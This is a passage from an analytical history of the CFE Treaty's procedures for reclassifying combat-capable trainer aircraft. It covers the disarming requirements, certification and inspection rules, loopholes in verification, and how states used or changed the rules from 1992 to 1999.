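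The multiplication mattered less than the figure of 4,400 suggests. The breakup of the Soviet Union added no two-seaters, so the successors could reclassify only those they had inherited. Each state now had a full allowance for a fraction of the old fleet, which probably made the overall cap irrelevant. The cap of 130 MiG-25Us could still have limited a successor that inherited most of them.

### The 40-month window

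A state had 40 months from the treaty's entry into force to reclassify its trainers, the same period as for all its other reductions. The official date of entry into force, printed at the front of the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's edition, is 9 November 1992, which would put the deadline in March 1996. But governments worked to a deadline in November 1995. That autumn, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan announced that they could not meet all their obligations in time.

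The 40-month reduction period therefore ran from July 1992 rather than from the treaty's formal entry into force in November. The parties had provisionally applied parts of the treaty since signature while waiting for every government to ratify. The Tractatenblad (1992), the Dutch government's treaty series, records that they extended this arrangement by three months in November 1991 and by another five in February 1992, which took it to July. Some of the new states had still not ratified by then, so the parties agreed to apply the whole treaty provisionally from 17 July and counted the reduction period from that day.

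A state had to complete at least 25 percent of its reductions in each category within 16 months (by November 1993), 60 percent within 28 months (by November 1994) and all of them within 40 months (by November 1995). Reclassified trainers counted towards these targets. For a surplus as large as the Soviet Union's 1,295 aircraft, the first target was 324, which a state with enough listed trainers could have met without destroying any aircraft. The equipment a state reduced had to have been in the area at signature and in its November 1990 declaration, so a state could not fly in extra two-seaters from beyond the Urals and claim credit for disarming them.

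By entry into force, each state had to tell all the other parties how many aircraft of each listed model it intended to disarm and certify, and how many it intended only to certify. The two totals together could not exceed 550. This gave the other governments an early idea of how many inspections to prepare for and how many of its surplus aircraft each state would keep flying.

The notice covered what a state intended to certify, and the Protocol on Aircraft Reclassification does not penalise a state for certifying fewer aircraft. It is less clear whether a state could certify more, because the protocol has no procedure for revising the notice. On the strictest reading, a state would have to keep to its first figures, but a government could reply that the text sets only two numerical limits, 550 and 130.

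Every trainer counted against its owner's ceiling until its certification was complete, whatever the owner had announced. A listed trainer that was still uncertified when the window closed could no longer be reclassified. Its owner could keep it and count it against the ceiling, or decommission it. However, an owner could normally have no more than 50 decommissioned combat aircraft and attack helicopters awaiting disposal at once.

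## Disarming the aircraft

The work an owner had to complete within the 40 months depended on what each aircraft had on board. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reclassification of Specific Models or Versions* sets out two ways to remove an aircraft from the count. An aircraft with any of the components that the protocol names has to go through total disarming and then certification, while one with none of them needs only certification. A MiG-21U that had lost its gunsight and launch rails but still had a weapon selector panel in the cockpit would have to go through both steps.

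### The four groups of components

A totally disarmed aircraft must be unable to use any type of weapon system. It must also be unable to operate reconnaissance systems or electronic warfare systems, which jam or listen to an opponent's radar and radio. If the requirement had covered only weapons, a trainer that had lost its gun but carried a reconnaissance camera would still have come close to the definition of a combat aircraft in Article II.

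The protocol sorts the parts that must come out into four groups.

| Group | What the parts do | Common examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon attachments | Hold the weapon on the aircraft | Bomb racks, missile launch rails, gun mountings |
| Weapon control units and panels | Select, arm and fire or release the weapon | Selector switches, firing circuits' control boxes |
| Aiming and guidance units | Point the weapon, or steer it after launch | Gunsights, missile guidance transmitters |
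| Electronic warfare and reconnaissance units, with their antennae | Jam, listen or take pictures | Jammers, cameras |

The terms are broad because one list had to cover seven models, from a late-1940s bomber to the MiG-25. Each owner had to work out which parts of its aircraft belonged in each group.

To attack a target, a pilot needs something to hang the weapon from, a way to select and arm it, and a signal that releases it. A sight helps a great deal, though a pilot can drop a bomb by eye. The protocol requires the removal of all of these, so an owner who wanted to rearm a trainer would have to restore most of the system or improvise substitutes. If only one had to be removed, a mechanic could rearm the aircraft by putting back a single part.

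The list is less thorough about reconnaissance. The first group covers fittings for attaching weapons, but no line covers fittings for cameras. An owner therefore had to remove the camera and its control panel, but could apparently leave the empty bay and its window. That might have mattered for the MiG-25U, since the MiG-25 family included reconnaissance aircraft.

### Parts that could not simply come out

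Some hardpoints, the strengthened places where an aircraft carries external loads, are part of the airframe, and cutting one out could weaken the wing. The protocol lets the owner keep a special weapons hardpoint of this kind if they make it unusable with weapons. It does not specify how, so an owner might have cut off the lugs that hold a bomb rack or welded over the holes for the rack's bolts.

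Other hardpoints are general-purpose and also carry loads that a trainer may still need, such as fuel tanks. On these, the owner had to disable only the elements that worked solely with the weapons equipment.

This left a possible weakness, because a fitting that can carry and release a fuel tank can in principle carry and release a bomb. Section III of the protocol opens with the broad standard that the aircraft must be incapable of using "any type of weapon system". But certification depends on whether the aircraft has any of the listed components. An owner who had removed everything on the list could claim to have finished, even if another government believed the aircraft could still drop a bomb. The protocol has no rule on whether the broad standard or the list prevails.

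Aiming and guidance units may stay untouched if they are "integral to navigation and flight control systems", presumably for safety. A gyroscope that measures how far the aircraft is banking may feed both the gunsight and the pilot's instruments, and without it the pilot could not fly safely in cloud. The exception applies only to aiming and guidance units, so a jammer or a weapon selector panel must be removed even if it is connected to the navigation equipment.

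The protocol does not define "integral", and the word could cover a lot in a modern fighter, where one computer may both navigate and calculate when to release a bomb. An owner could argue that the whole computer had to stay. The older aircraft on the list were more likely to have a separate unit for each job, so the exception probably covered less in practice than its wording allows.

The owner also had to disable the electrical circuits of the weapon, electronic warfare and reconnaissance systems by removing their wires. These run in bundles through the wings and fuselage, often where mechanics cannot reach them without taking the aircraft apart. Where removal was "not technically practicable", the owner could instead cut out sections in accessible areas. A missing section is harder to repair than a simple cut because the ends no longer meet, but a mechanic could reach the same place to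 splice in new wire. The protocol does not specify who judges what is practicable, so the decision was left to the owner in the first instance.

The owner also chose the tools and methods. The official US commentary on the reduction rules, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis*, explains that under a nearly identical clause on destroying equipment, a state could use either plastic explosive or TNT, as long as the result met the standard. An air force could likewise unbolt a launch rail or saw it off.

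### The information due 42 days in advance

At least 42 days before an owner disarmed its first aircraft of each model or version, it had to send the other parties a package of technical information. The package contained:

- a block diagram, which shows the main components as boxes and the connections between them as lines;
- a general description of the disarming process, with a list of the components to be removed;
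- two photographs for each of those components, one with the part in place and one of the same spot after its removal.

The diagram had to include all the major components of the weapon systems, including any the owner planned to keep. Another government could compare the diagram with the removal list to see what would stay. For example, an aiming unit that the owner meant to keep because it was integral to navigation should have appeared in the diagram but not on the list.

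The owner had to supply photographs of the empty spaces six weeks before disarming its first aircraft, and it is unclear how it could do so. The most likely explanation is that it would take the parts out of a trial aircraft to photograph the spaces, and that this did not yet count as "total disarming".

The official US analysis of the protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, gives two purposes for the package. It let the other states judge in advance whether the planned disarming was adequate, and it made the finished aircraft easier to inspect. The second purpose mattered because inspectors had no right to watch the disarming. They saw only the result, though they could enter the cockpit and have panels removed, according to the inspection agency's history on the Federation of American Scientists site. The photographs would show them which panel to open and what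 the space behind it should look like.

The other states received the package for information and had no vote on the plan. New methods of destroying equipment, by contrast, needed the approval of the Joint Consultative Group. A government that thought a disarming plan was too weak could tell the owner during the six weeks. If the owner went ahead anyway, the government would have to contest the result at certification.

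One package covered every aircraft of the same model and version, so a state that disarmed 200 MiG-21Us of the same version had to send only one package. This relied on the aircraft being alike, but air forces modify their aircraft over decades of service, and an individual trainer might have had a component that did not appear in the photographs.

The information was also sensitive, since a diagram of how a fighter aims and fires its weapons could help an opponent. The risk of sharing it was probably low for the MiG-21 and MiG-23, which the Soviet Union had exported widely, but would have been higher for the F-16.

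This requirement also applied to aircraft that needed only certification. The US analysis describes the shorter route as intended for trainers that "have never been armed", but under the protocol's wording, eligibility depends only on what is in the aircraft at the time. An owner could therefore have stripped an aircraft privately and presented it as one with nothing to remove. The protocol guards against this by requiring the owner, at the first such certification, to send the same diagram, description and photographs for an armed version of the same type. Inspectors would then know which parts the aircraft should not contain.

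### What disarming left behind

A disarmed trainer lost only the components that let it fight. It kept its fuselage, wings, engine and fuel tanks and flew as well as before, whereas a destroyed combat aircraft ended up with its fuselage crushed or in three pieces. The protocol does not require an owner to destroy the components removed from a trainer, hand them over or report where they went, so they might be stored in the same hangar as the aircraft.

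The negotiators wrote stricter rules for aircraft put on static display. Under the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment*, an owner who removed the engine from such an aircraft also had to damage the mounts so that the engine "cannot be refitted", even though the aircraft would never fly again. A listed trainer would go on flying, but its weapon control units only had to be removed.

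Damage to the mounts was also visible to inspectors. In 2003, Russian inspectors checked an American A-10 attack aircraft used for ground instruction at Incirlik, an air base in Turkey. *Russian military experts conduct CFE inspection at Incirlik* (2003) reports that some of its engine mounting points had been cut off as "a gesture of good faith", beyond what the treaty required. Owners of disarmed trainers could likewise wreck the mounts of the weapon control units, but had no duty to do so.

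The negotiators also considered spare parts when they wrote the rules for artillery. A state had to destroy both a gun's tube and its breech, the mechanism at the rear that holds the shell. Some guns have replaceable tubes, and according to the US commentary on the reduction rules, a spare tube on a surviving breech would have made the gun usable again. A trainer's weapon control units were also replaceable, and an air force that also flew the single-seat fighter would have had the same units or similar ones in stock.

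The closest parallel to the trainers is the MT-LB, a Soviet armoured vehicle that could either carry infantry or tow guns. The Soviet Union wanted to keep its artillery tractors out of the count, and NATO agreed on condition that the Soviets modify them. The owner had to remove the seats on the left side and weld ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points. According to the US analysis, the Soviet Union reported that it had already modified all but 1,300 of its 10,200 MT-LBs when it signed the treaty. Like the trainers, these vehicles stayed in military service. Their welded racks occupied the space where soldiers would have sat, whereas disarming a trainer mostly left empty spaces.

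The phrase "incapable of further employment" implies that a disarmed trainer should stay disarmed, and an aircraft with its weapons equipment back in place would no longer meet the conditions for leaving the count. But the Protocol on Aircraft Reclassification has no general clause against restoration. The Protocol on Reduction does, and the US commentary calls it "a critical provision" because it gives governments a standard to apply when they disagree about the detailed procedures. A NATO lawyer might have argued that this clause covered reclassification too. That argument is flawed because the clause also bars "further use" for military purposes, and training military pilots is a military use.

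### How serious the risk was

The main reasons to treat the trainers as a small risk are their age and limited combat value. Rearming them would also have taken away aircraft that the Soviet air force needed for teaching. Mechanics would have had to rearm hundreds of them, one at a time, to make a noticeable difference to the military balance in Europe.

However, an owner could have reversed the process, because it had the drawings and the mechanics who had removed the parts, and it could have kept the parts. Some parts would have been harder to restore than others. Launch rails and cockpit panels are built to be replaced. Wiring removed along the whole length of the fuselage would take much longer to restore than wiring with a section missing under an access panel, so the exception for impracticable cases also affected how quickly an aircraft could return to combat use.

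The US analysis does not estimate how long rearming would take, but Koulik and Kokoski report contemporary views on similar problems with other equipment. NATO objected to the Soviet exemption for special Mi-24 helicopters because they could be "converted to attack helicopters quickly", but acknowledged that there were few of them. By one estimate, tanks in storage could be ready in three hours, or in six if their owner kept the turrets 200 kilometres away, provided it had enough soldiers to reassemble the tanks. Koulik and Kokoski also thought that a limit on extra tank armour would have been useless, since an owner could add the armour after each inspection.

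These examples suggest that storing parts separately from equipment delays reassembly only a little if the equipment was made to take them. They are only a rough guide to the trainers, because a tank turret can be removed and refitted as a unit, while a fully disarmed aircraft would need new wiring, repaired hardpoints and tests of the whole system before a pilot could trust it with live weapons. Days or weeks per aircraft seems a more reasonable guess than hours, and less if the owner had chosen the easiest way of complying.

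The argument that the risk was small is the stronger one, but it rests more on the age of the aircraft and the cap of 550 than on the disarming. A state allowed to disarm and keep 550 modern fighters in the same way could have held a large reserve of combat aircraft outside the count. Disarming did give inspectors a clear test. An armed L-39 could be legal or illegal depending on how much armament basic training required, but a weapon selector panel in the cockpit of a certified MiG-21U was prohibited whatever its owner said it was for.

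## Certifying the aircraft and keeping it checked

Certification, the procedure that took a trainer out of the count, gave inspectors their first chance to look for forbidden components. Under the Protocol on Aircraft Reclassification, the owner gave notice, made the aircraft available to inspectors, gave a second notice when it had finished, and then waited 30 days for objections. The Protocol requires neither an examination nor a certificate. The steps were the same whether the owner had disarmed the trainer or it had never had weapons fittings.

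### The two notices

Section IX of the Protocol on Inspection, as printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office edition of the treaty, required an owner to notify all the other parties at least 15 days before it certified any trainers, and again within seven days after it finished.

| Information | Notice in advance | Notice of completion |
|---|---|---|
| Certification site | Yes, with coordinates | Yes |
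| Dates | Planned | Actual |
| Aircraft, by type, model or version | Estimated number | Number certified |
| Manufacturer's serial number of each aircraft | Yes | Yes |
| Unit or location the aircraft came from | Yes | No |
| Unit or location that would receive it | Yes | Yes |
| Where and by when inspectors had to arrive | Yes | No |

The serial numbers mattered because a certified MiG-21U and an armed one might be on the same airfield, and only the armed one would count. Other governments could also compare the two notices: if the first listed 40 serial numbers and the second listed 38, two aircraft had dropped out and still counted. Governments could use the name of the receiving unit to know where to look for each aircraft in later years.

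States had to certify trainers within the area of application, but not necessarily at the reduction sites where they cut up tanks and aircraft. A state could therefore certify trainers at their home airfield. States Parties in the same group could also share a certification location.

### What inspectors could see

Any party could send inspectors to a certification, but it had to announce its team at least 96 hours before arrival, compared with 36 hours for a routine inspection. The longer notice probably put inspectors at little disadvantage, since the owner had already chosen the place and date.

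The owner could not refuse the team, and the visit did not count against the quotas that limited routine inspections. If it had, a government might have saved its inspections for fighter bases and left the trainers unchecked. The owner did not have to accept more than one team at a time at each site, so it helped that several governments could send a joint team.

A team had up to nine inspectors, who could split into three groups. It could stay for two days unless the two sides agreed otherwise. The treaty did not limit how many aircraft an owner could certify at once. If an owner had presented 50 trainers together, three groups working eight-hour days would each have had slightly under an hour per aircraft.

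The owner had to let inspectors enter the cockpit and the rest of the interior and check the serial number. If inspectors asked, the escorts (the host's officials who accompanied them) also had to remove any access panel covering a place from which the owner had taken components or wiring.

Inspectors could not watch the aircraft being disarmed. The official US commentary on the inspection rules, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, contrasts this with the destruction of equipment, where inspectors could stay for the whole process and mark items beforehand to recognise them afterwards. For a trainer, seeing the result was mostly enough, because a missing control panel is as obvious after the work as during it. But watching the mechanics would also have shown inspectors how long each part took to remove, and so roughly how long it might take to put back.

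Inspectors also had no right to test anything. When a state certified that an attack helicopter had lost its guided weapons capability, inspectors could ask to see weapon system components switched on, though the owner could decline. The rules for trainers did not include a right to ask. Inspectors could bring cameras, torches, tape measures and a few other listed items, but needed the host's approval for anything else, such as a meter for testing circuits. They could see that a section of wire was missing, but might not be able to tell what a remaining wire was connected to.

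The owner could shroud sensitive items, even at certification, as long as this did not conflict with the rest of the treaty. Presumably the owner could cover a secret radio but not the space where a weapon selector had been.

Inspectors had the right to have panels opened only where the owner had taken out parts under the reclassification rules. If a trainer had never had weapons fittings, its owner had taken nothing out, so on a literal reading inspectors could sit in the cockpit but could not insist that the escorts open a panel. The diagram and photographs of an armed version would show them where a component might be hidden, but they might need the owner's permission to look there.

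### Questions that an inspection left open

The treaty calls an unresolved question of fact an "ambiguity". If an inspector found, for example, a bundle of wires that did not appear in the owner's photographs, the escorts had to explain it promptly. If the inspectors were not satisfied, they could photograph the wires, unless the escorts had declared them a "sensitive point". The question, the answer and any photographs then went into the inspection report.

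The treaty sets no standard for how good the escorts' answers must be. According to the US commentary, escorts must clarify but need not prove their answers beyond a reasonable doubt, and the rules try to balance the interests of both sides.

The team had to write its report before leaving, and the escorts could add comments. The report listed the aircraft inspected and any serial numbers the team had recorded. Either side could send it to other parties, so a government that had sent no inspectors could still learn what an ally had found. Nobody could publish the findings without the inspecting state's consent. The inspected state had no such veto because, according to the commentary, the aim was to let the inspecting state share its results freely, especially within NATO.

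To stop the reclassification, a government had to notify all the other parties of an ambiguity within 30 days of receiving the completion notice; an entry in the report was not enough. The 30 days gave specialists at home time to compare the team's findings with the owner's diagram and photographs.

### When nobody objected

If 30 days passed without such a notice, the certification stood, even if nobody had inspected the aircraft. Other governments did not have to send a team, and if the owner had needed their approval, a defence ministry could have held up the process by failing to reply. The disadvantage was that a trainer could leave the count on its owner's word alone.

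The trainer still counted until its certification was complete, but the rules are somewhat unclear about when that was. Under the Protocol on Aircraft Reclassification, certification is complete when the owner has finished the procedures, provided that nobody objects within 30 days. This could mean that, if nobody objects, certification dates from the day the owner finished. Article VIII of the treaty also seems to support an earlier date, since it treats equipment as reduced once the owner has carried out the procedures and given the required notices. The US commentary on inspection instead puts completion 30 days after the final notice.

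The difference mattered most near the end of the 40-month window. An owner that sent its completion notice ten days before the deadline would have met it under the first reading but missed it by 20 days under the American one. A cautious owner would have sent the notice at least 30 days ahead.

### How one state could block a reclassification

A single government could suspend a reclassification by reporting an ambiguity, and the aircraft would count toward the treaty's limits until the parties resolved it. The government did not have to inspect the aircraft first or submit evidence. The protocol sets no deadline for resolving the ambiguity and does not specify who decides when it is resolved.

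In their analysis of the reclassification rules, US officials acknowledged that one state could delay or even prevent a reclassification by raising an ambiguity and never resolving it. They added that the parties could take the matter to the Joint Consultative Group. But the group decides by consensus, so the objecting state could block a decision there too. The group could still put political pressure on that state, because the state's diplomats would have to defend the objection in front of all the other parties.

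An objection could affect many aircraft at once. Suppose a state certified 100 MiG-23Us that still had an aiming unit, claiming the unit was integral to navigation. If another government disputed the claim, all 100 would be in doubt. If the dispute lasted past the end of the window and the state was counting on those reclassifications to get under its ceiling, it would have to give up 100 other aircraft or break the limit. States could reduce this risk by certifying a few aircraft of each version early, before disarming the rest.

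It makes sense to keep a disputed trainer in the count, because removing an armed one by mistake would leave the other parties facing a combat aircraft that no ceiling covers. If the objection turns out to be wrong, the owner loses some room under its ceiling for a time but can still fly the aircraft. That justifies a delay while governments examine a doubt, but not letting one government delay forever. The negotiators could have required a second inspection within a fixed period and then let the certification stand unless the inspectors found a listed component.

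A government that abused the rule could have faced the same treatment if it had attack helicopters to convert to combat support helicopters, because the 30-day procedure also applied to those conversions.

### One aircraft, day by day

The timeline below is for a MiG-21U that is the first aircraft of its version to be disarmed. It assumes that the work takes ten days, certification takes two, and the owner uses all seven days allowed for the completion notice.

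| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The owner sends the technical package, due 42 days before disarming |
| 42 | Mechanics begin to disarm the aircraft |
| 45 | The owner gives 15 days' notice of certification |
| 52 | Mechanics finish |
| 55 | Last day for another state to announce a team arriving on day 59 |
| 59 | The team arrives in the country |
| 60 to 62 | The owner certifies the aircraft while the team inspects it |
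| 69 | Last day for the completion notice |
| 99 | Last day to report an ambiguity |
| 100 | If nobody has objected, the aircraft no longer counts |

The fixed waiting periods take up most of the 100 days. The owner can shorten the process a little by giving notice of certification while the mechanics are still working, as it does here. Later aircraft of the same version would not need another technical package, so the process would take about 54 days from the notice of certification, or 47 if the owner sent the completion notice as soon as it finished. This was a small part of a 40-month window.

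### Reports and inspections in later years

The owner of a certified trainer still had to report it every year and open it to inspection. Inspectors on routine visits could examine it more closely than they could a fighter. They could not demand access to an F-16 to find out whether it was an A or a C model, because the treaty lists only "F-16". But if the escorts declared that a MiG-21U had been certified, inspectors could examine its interior just as they could at certification.

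Inspectors also gave little warning. The host country knew at least 36 hours ahead that a team was coming, but the team named the first site only after arriving in the country. The host then normally had nine hours to take the team there. If removing the weapons equipment from a rearmed trainer took days, its owner could not have finished before the inspectors reached the site.

However, the owner could have flown the trainer to another base. When fighters were missing from a site, the escorts had to explain the difference from the latest report and give the aircraft's temporary location. For reclassified trainers, the escorts only had to tell inspectors how many were at the site and where. Inspectors could compare this number with the owner's last report and ask about any gap, but they had no right to follow the missing trainers to their new location.

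Inspectors might also have had no right to visit a base that held only reclassified trainers. They could visit a "declared site" without the host's consent, and the *Protocol on Inspection* counts places where such trainers are regularly present as part of a declared site's territory. But a site generally had to hold equipment limited by the treaty to qualify as a declared site.

To count as a military airfield, a base must have at least six aircraft or helicopters that regularly fly from it. According to the US commentary on inspection, reclassified trainers can make up that number, but an airfield qualifies for routine inspection only if equipment limited by the treaty is regularly present. On that reading, a base with 30 certified MiG-21Us and no fighters would be a military airfield, but inspectors could not insist on visiting it.

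Another state could request a challenge inspection of such a base, but the host had to accept only one a year across its whole territory. If a host secretly rearmed its trainers and then refused an inspection, its assurance that the area held no equipment limited by the treaty would arguably have been false, because the trainers would be combat aircraft again.

The treaty raised the quotas for routine inspections during the 120 days after the reduction period ended, so that governments could check whether the others had met their limits. This was also a good time to open up trainers that nobody had inspected when they were certified.

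### Ways the process could fail

Some failures would have been obvious from the notices, while others would have come to light only if someone opened the aircraft.

| What could go wrong | How it would show | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| The owner sends a notice late or leaves something out | The other parties check its date and contents | They can report an ambiguity, and the trainer still counts |
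| The owner leaves a forbidden component in place | Inspectors compare the aircraft with the diagram and photographs | Their government can report an ambiguity within 30 days |
| The owner passes off an armed trainer as a certified one | The serial number is not in the completion notice | The armed trainer counts |
| Nobody inspects the certification | No inspection report exists | The certification stands after 30 days |
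| A government objects and refuses to settle | All the parties have its notice | The trainer counts while diplomats argue |
| The window closes before certification is complete | The dates in the notices show it | The owner can no longer reclassify the trainer |
| The owner rearms a certified trainer | Inspectors find the components on a later visit | Their government can raise it in the Joint Consultative Group |
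| The owner moves certified trainers to a base with no fighters | The annual report gives their new location | Inspectors may have no right to visit |

Two of these failures together would have left the most serious gap. If nobody inspected a trainer at certification and its owner then kept it at a base with no fighters, it could have flown for years without a foreign inspector looking inside it. Other governments would have had to rely on their own intelligence. Satellite photographs might show bombs under the wings, but they could not show a weapon selector panel in the cockpit.

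Even proof that a trainer had been rearmed might not have returned it to the count. The Protocol on Aircraft Reclassification has no procedure for that, so a dispute with the owner would go to the Joint Consultative Group, where the owner could block any decision.

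## How the trainer rules were used from 1992 onward

Governments had from July 1992 to November 1995 to reclassify their trainers, but there is little public record of what they did. There appears to be no published total, by state or by model, of the aircraft they notified, disarmed or certified, and no published total of certification inspections.

This is partly because states sent their notices to one another, not to the public, and partly because the public statistics concentrate on equipment that counts against a ceiling. The UK Ministry of Defence's annual figures on the treaty (2017) list other countries' combat aircraft back to 2000, but include primary trainers only for Britain. A Ukrainian MiG-21U would have dropped out of those tables once Ukraine certified it as unarmed.

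### What the aircraft totals reveal

The best partial evidence is the number of combat aircraft each state declared. The Federation of American Scientists' *Residual Levels*, a chapter of the inspection agency's history, gives each state's holdings in November 1995 and the change since July 1992. Adding the two gives the number each state held in July 1992. By that count, only three of the eight Soviet successor states exceeded the ceilings agreed at Tashkent.

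| | July 1992 | Tashkent ceiling | Surplus | November 1995 | Against the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,624 | 3,450 | 1,174 | 2,986 | 464 below |
| Ukraine | 1,648 | 1,090 | 558 | 1,008 | 82 below |
| Belarus | 390 | 260 | 130 | 335 | 75 above |

The three surpluses add up to 1,862. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reduction Years* gives separate figures that add up to the same total. It puts the original Soviet obligation at 1,461 combat aircraft and reports that the successors' declarations of December 1992 exceeded it by 401. The 1,461 is 166 more than the surplus of 1,295 that the Soviet Union declared at signature, which fits Woolsey's testimony that Moscow later raised its total by 100 to 200.

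The history attributes the 1992 mismatches partly to confusion over inventories in the new states. Some of the old aircraft that Moscow had not declared may also have appeared in their new owners' records.

These totals limit how much reclassification can have contributed. Russia could remove at most 550 trainers, so it had to deal with at least 624 of its 1,174 surplus aircraft another way. Ukraine's surplus of 558 almost matched its allowance under a literal reading, but it probably inherited far fewer than 550 two-seaters of the listed models.

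The totals do not show how many trainers each state reclassified, because a certified trainer left the count in the same way as a fighter cut into three pieces. Some aircraft also left the count for reasons other than treaty reductions. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Russia, Poland and Ukraine cut more equipment than required because they were short of money, and other states exported some.

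Russia seems to have needed the exemption less than the Soviet Union had expected to. Its final figure was 464 aircraft below its ceiling, so it could have kept several hundred armed two-seaters and counted them toward the limit. The Eastern group as a whole declared 5,873 combat aircraft, 927 below its ceiling. The Soviet air force had wanted to keep every aircraft it could during the 1990 negotiations, but by 1995 Russia could not afford to fill its quota.

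Russia may still have reclassified many trainers early on. It had to complete a quarter of its reductions, about 294 aircraft, by November 1993, and certified trainers counted towards that target. Air force planners in 1992 also could not have known how far their budgets would fall.

Belarus held more aircraft than its limit allowed, but it postponed reductions during the third year because of economic problems. The Federation of American Scientists says it still had to reduce 88 aircraft, somewhat more than the 75 implied by its declared holdings. Any listed trainers among them could no longer be reclassified, because the period for doing so had ended.

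NATO had little reason to use the procedure. The United States held 334 combat aircraft, well below its national ceiling of 784. Germany's holdings fell by 462 between 1992 and 1995, the largest drop in the alliance. The published table does not separate former East German aircraft from the rest or show what happened to them.

### What inspectors argued about

American teams carried out 45 inspections of declared sites and six challenge inspections in the three years to November 1995, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Declared Site and Challenge Inspections Continue*. These figures do not include certification inspections. The teams recorded seven ambiguities, all of them about access to part of a site and none about a trainer.

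Three of the seven arose in Belarus, three in Ukraine and one in the Czech Republic. The usual problem was the site diagram the escorts handed over on arrival. In April 1993, at Marina Gorka in Belarus, the diagram left out parts of the military facility, and the escorts would not let the team into them. Belarusian officials said only the inspected state could decide a site's boundaries. The Americans disagreed, recorded the ambiguity and inspected the rest.

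The case most relevant to trainers occurred at Stryy, Ukraine, in March 1995. A team inspecting the 10th Aviation Base asked to see a storage area inside the outermost fence, but the escorts refused because their diagram ended at an inner fence. The account does not suggest that the area held anything forbidden. However, a storage area on an air base is an obvious place to keep launch rails and weapon panels removed from trainers, and a boundary dispute could keep inspectors from finding them.

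The same argument about boundaries was still going on nearly two years after Marina Gorka. Those ambiguities did not stop anyone's reductions, because the teams recorded them during routine inspections. But an ambiguity over a trainer's certification would have suspended that aircraft's reclassification, and a dispute as long as the one over site diagrams would have used up more than half of the 40-month window.

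In April 1994 an American team made a challenge inspection at Arkhangelsk in Russia, where coastal defence and naval aviation forces were stationed. Routine inspections did not cover these forces, but Russia let the team in. Another government could have used a challenge inspection to visit a base that held only reclassified trainers, if the host agreed.

### The 1996 review

The parties held their first review conference in Vienna in May 1996. *On-Site Inspections Under the CFE Treaty*, the inspection agency's history by Harahan and Kuhn, reprints the conference's Final Document. By the time of the conference, the parties had reduced more than 58,000 pieces of equipment across all five categories and carried out over 2,500 inspections.

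Governments had also mostly kept to the timetable. According to IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, they had completed more than 70 percent of all reductions by the end of the second phase in November 1994, compared with the 60 percent the treaty required.

Trainers can have been only a small part of the 58,000 items. If one state had used the full allowance of 550, its trainers would have made up less than 1 percent of the total. That may be why general accounts of the treaty's success pass over them. The overall figures are therefore poor evidence of how well the trainer procedure worked. A disarmed MiG was also harder to check than a tank with a severed gun, because a government had to know which components should be missing.

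At the review, the parties were less satisfied with the existing types list. They had not updated it since signature, and they acknowledged that it needed correcting. The 60-day deadline for starting work on an update had evidently not been enough to keep the list current.

The conference also discussed the definition of combat aircraft. It is unclear from public accounts whether any government wanted to change how the definition treated trainers, or whether later corrections to the list affected any trainers. The Joint Consultative Group handled such corrections in confidence.

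### Britain's primary trainers

Britain's statistics show the lighter treatment of primary trainers in practice. Each year the Joint Arms Control Implementation Group, a British military body, directed all units to report their equipment in detail. Britain sent the results to its treaty partners by 15 December, and the ministry later published a version of them.

The number of British primary trainers fell by 43 percent between 2007 and 2017, according to the UK Ministry of Defence. Combat aircraft numbers fell by 46 percent and attack helicopter numbers by 48 percent. Britain declared 620 aircraft of all kinds in 2017, the same as in 2016 and 445 fewer than in 2007.

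Britain's uncounted trainers and counted combat aircraft declined at nearly the same rate, and the ratio of trainers to combat aircraft rose by only about 6 percent. A state exploiting the exemption might instead have built up its trainers as its combat aircraft declined. This is weak evidence about the exemption, though, because Britain was well below its aircraft ceiling and gained nothing by shifting aircraft into an uncounted class. The published figures also exclude naval equipment and anything based outside the treaty's area, such as in the Falkland Islands.

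They do show that a government could keep reporting an uncounted class of aircraft for decades without much trouble. Outsiders could not make the same comparison for Russia, which stopped supplying data on both its trainers and its fighters when it suspended its participation in December 2007.

### The adapted treaty left the terms alone

In November 1999 the parties, by then 30 states, signed a revised version of the treaty in Istanbul. It would have replaced the ceilings for the two alliances with a ceiling for each country, but it never entered into force. The OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999), which contains the revisions, leaves the Protocol on Aircraft Reclassification almost unchanged in substance.

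Article 23 of the agreement keeps the seven models, the caps of 550 and 130, the 40-month window, and the choice between disarming with certification and certification alone. It still lets one state suspend a reclassification by reporting an ambiguity within 30 days. Most of its changes update cross-references, for example to point to the new national ceilings. It does not amend the protocol's section on what owners had to remove, so the doubts about fittings that could carry either fuel tanks or bombs would have remained.

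The 1999 negotiators also left the definition of combat aircraft unchanged, although the 1996 review conference had discussed it. They amended six other definitions in Article II. The UK Ministry of Defence was still using the 1990 wording in 2017, including the sentence that excludes primary trainers.

The 1999 text is modest evidence that each Soviet successor state had its own allowance of 550 trainers. This time governments replaced the trainer clause instead of leaving it unchanged, and they again gave the right to "each State Party", while keeping a combined total for the successors' special Mi-24 helicopters. The evidence is only modest because the reduction period had ended four years earlier, so governments had little reason to argue about the number. Read literally, the clause let the 30 parties exempt a combined 16,500 trainers, including 550 for Iceland, which had no combat aircraft.

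The reclassification window might have mattered again if other European states had joined the adapted treaty, which was open to them. Each would have negotiated the time limit for its reductions when it joined, and a state with old Soviet two-seaters could have asked for time to reclassify them. But the protocol still set the limit at 40 months after "entry into force of the Treaty", and it does not specify whether a new member's 40 months would have begun on the day it joined.

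### No well-known case of rearming

There is no well-known case of a state rearming a certified trainer, of a government blocking a reclassification by reporting an ambiguity, or of a dispute over whether a particular aircraft was a primary trainer. This is mildly reassuring, but it does not prove that every owner complied.

Inspectors would probably have missed an isolated violation. In each of the three reduction years, a state had to accept routine inspections equal in number to 10 percent of its objects of verification, which are mostly military units. If an air force had certified some trainers in November 1993 and rearmed them soon afterwards, inspectors choosing units at random would have had about a 19 percent chance (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) of visiting the trainers' unit in the next two years. This is only a rough guide because inspectors did not choose at random, and they would still have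 had to look inside the right aircraft. The chance of a routine visit might have been zero for trainers at a base with no fighters.

A dispute might also have stayed private. Governments could settle questions about a trainer through diplomatic channels or in the Joint Consultative Group, and the treaty restricted what they could publish from inspection reports.

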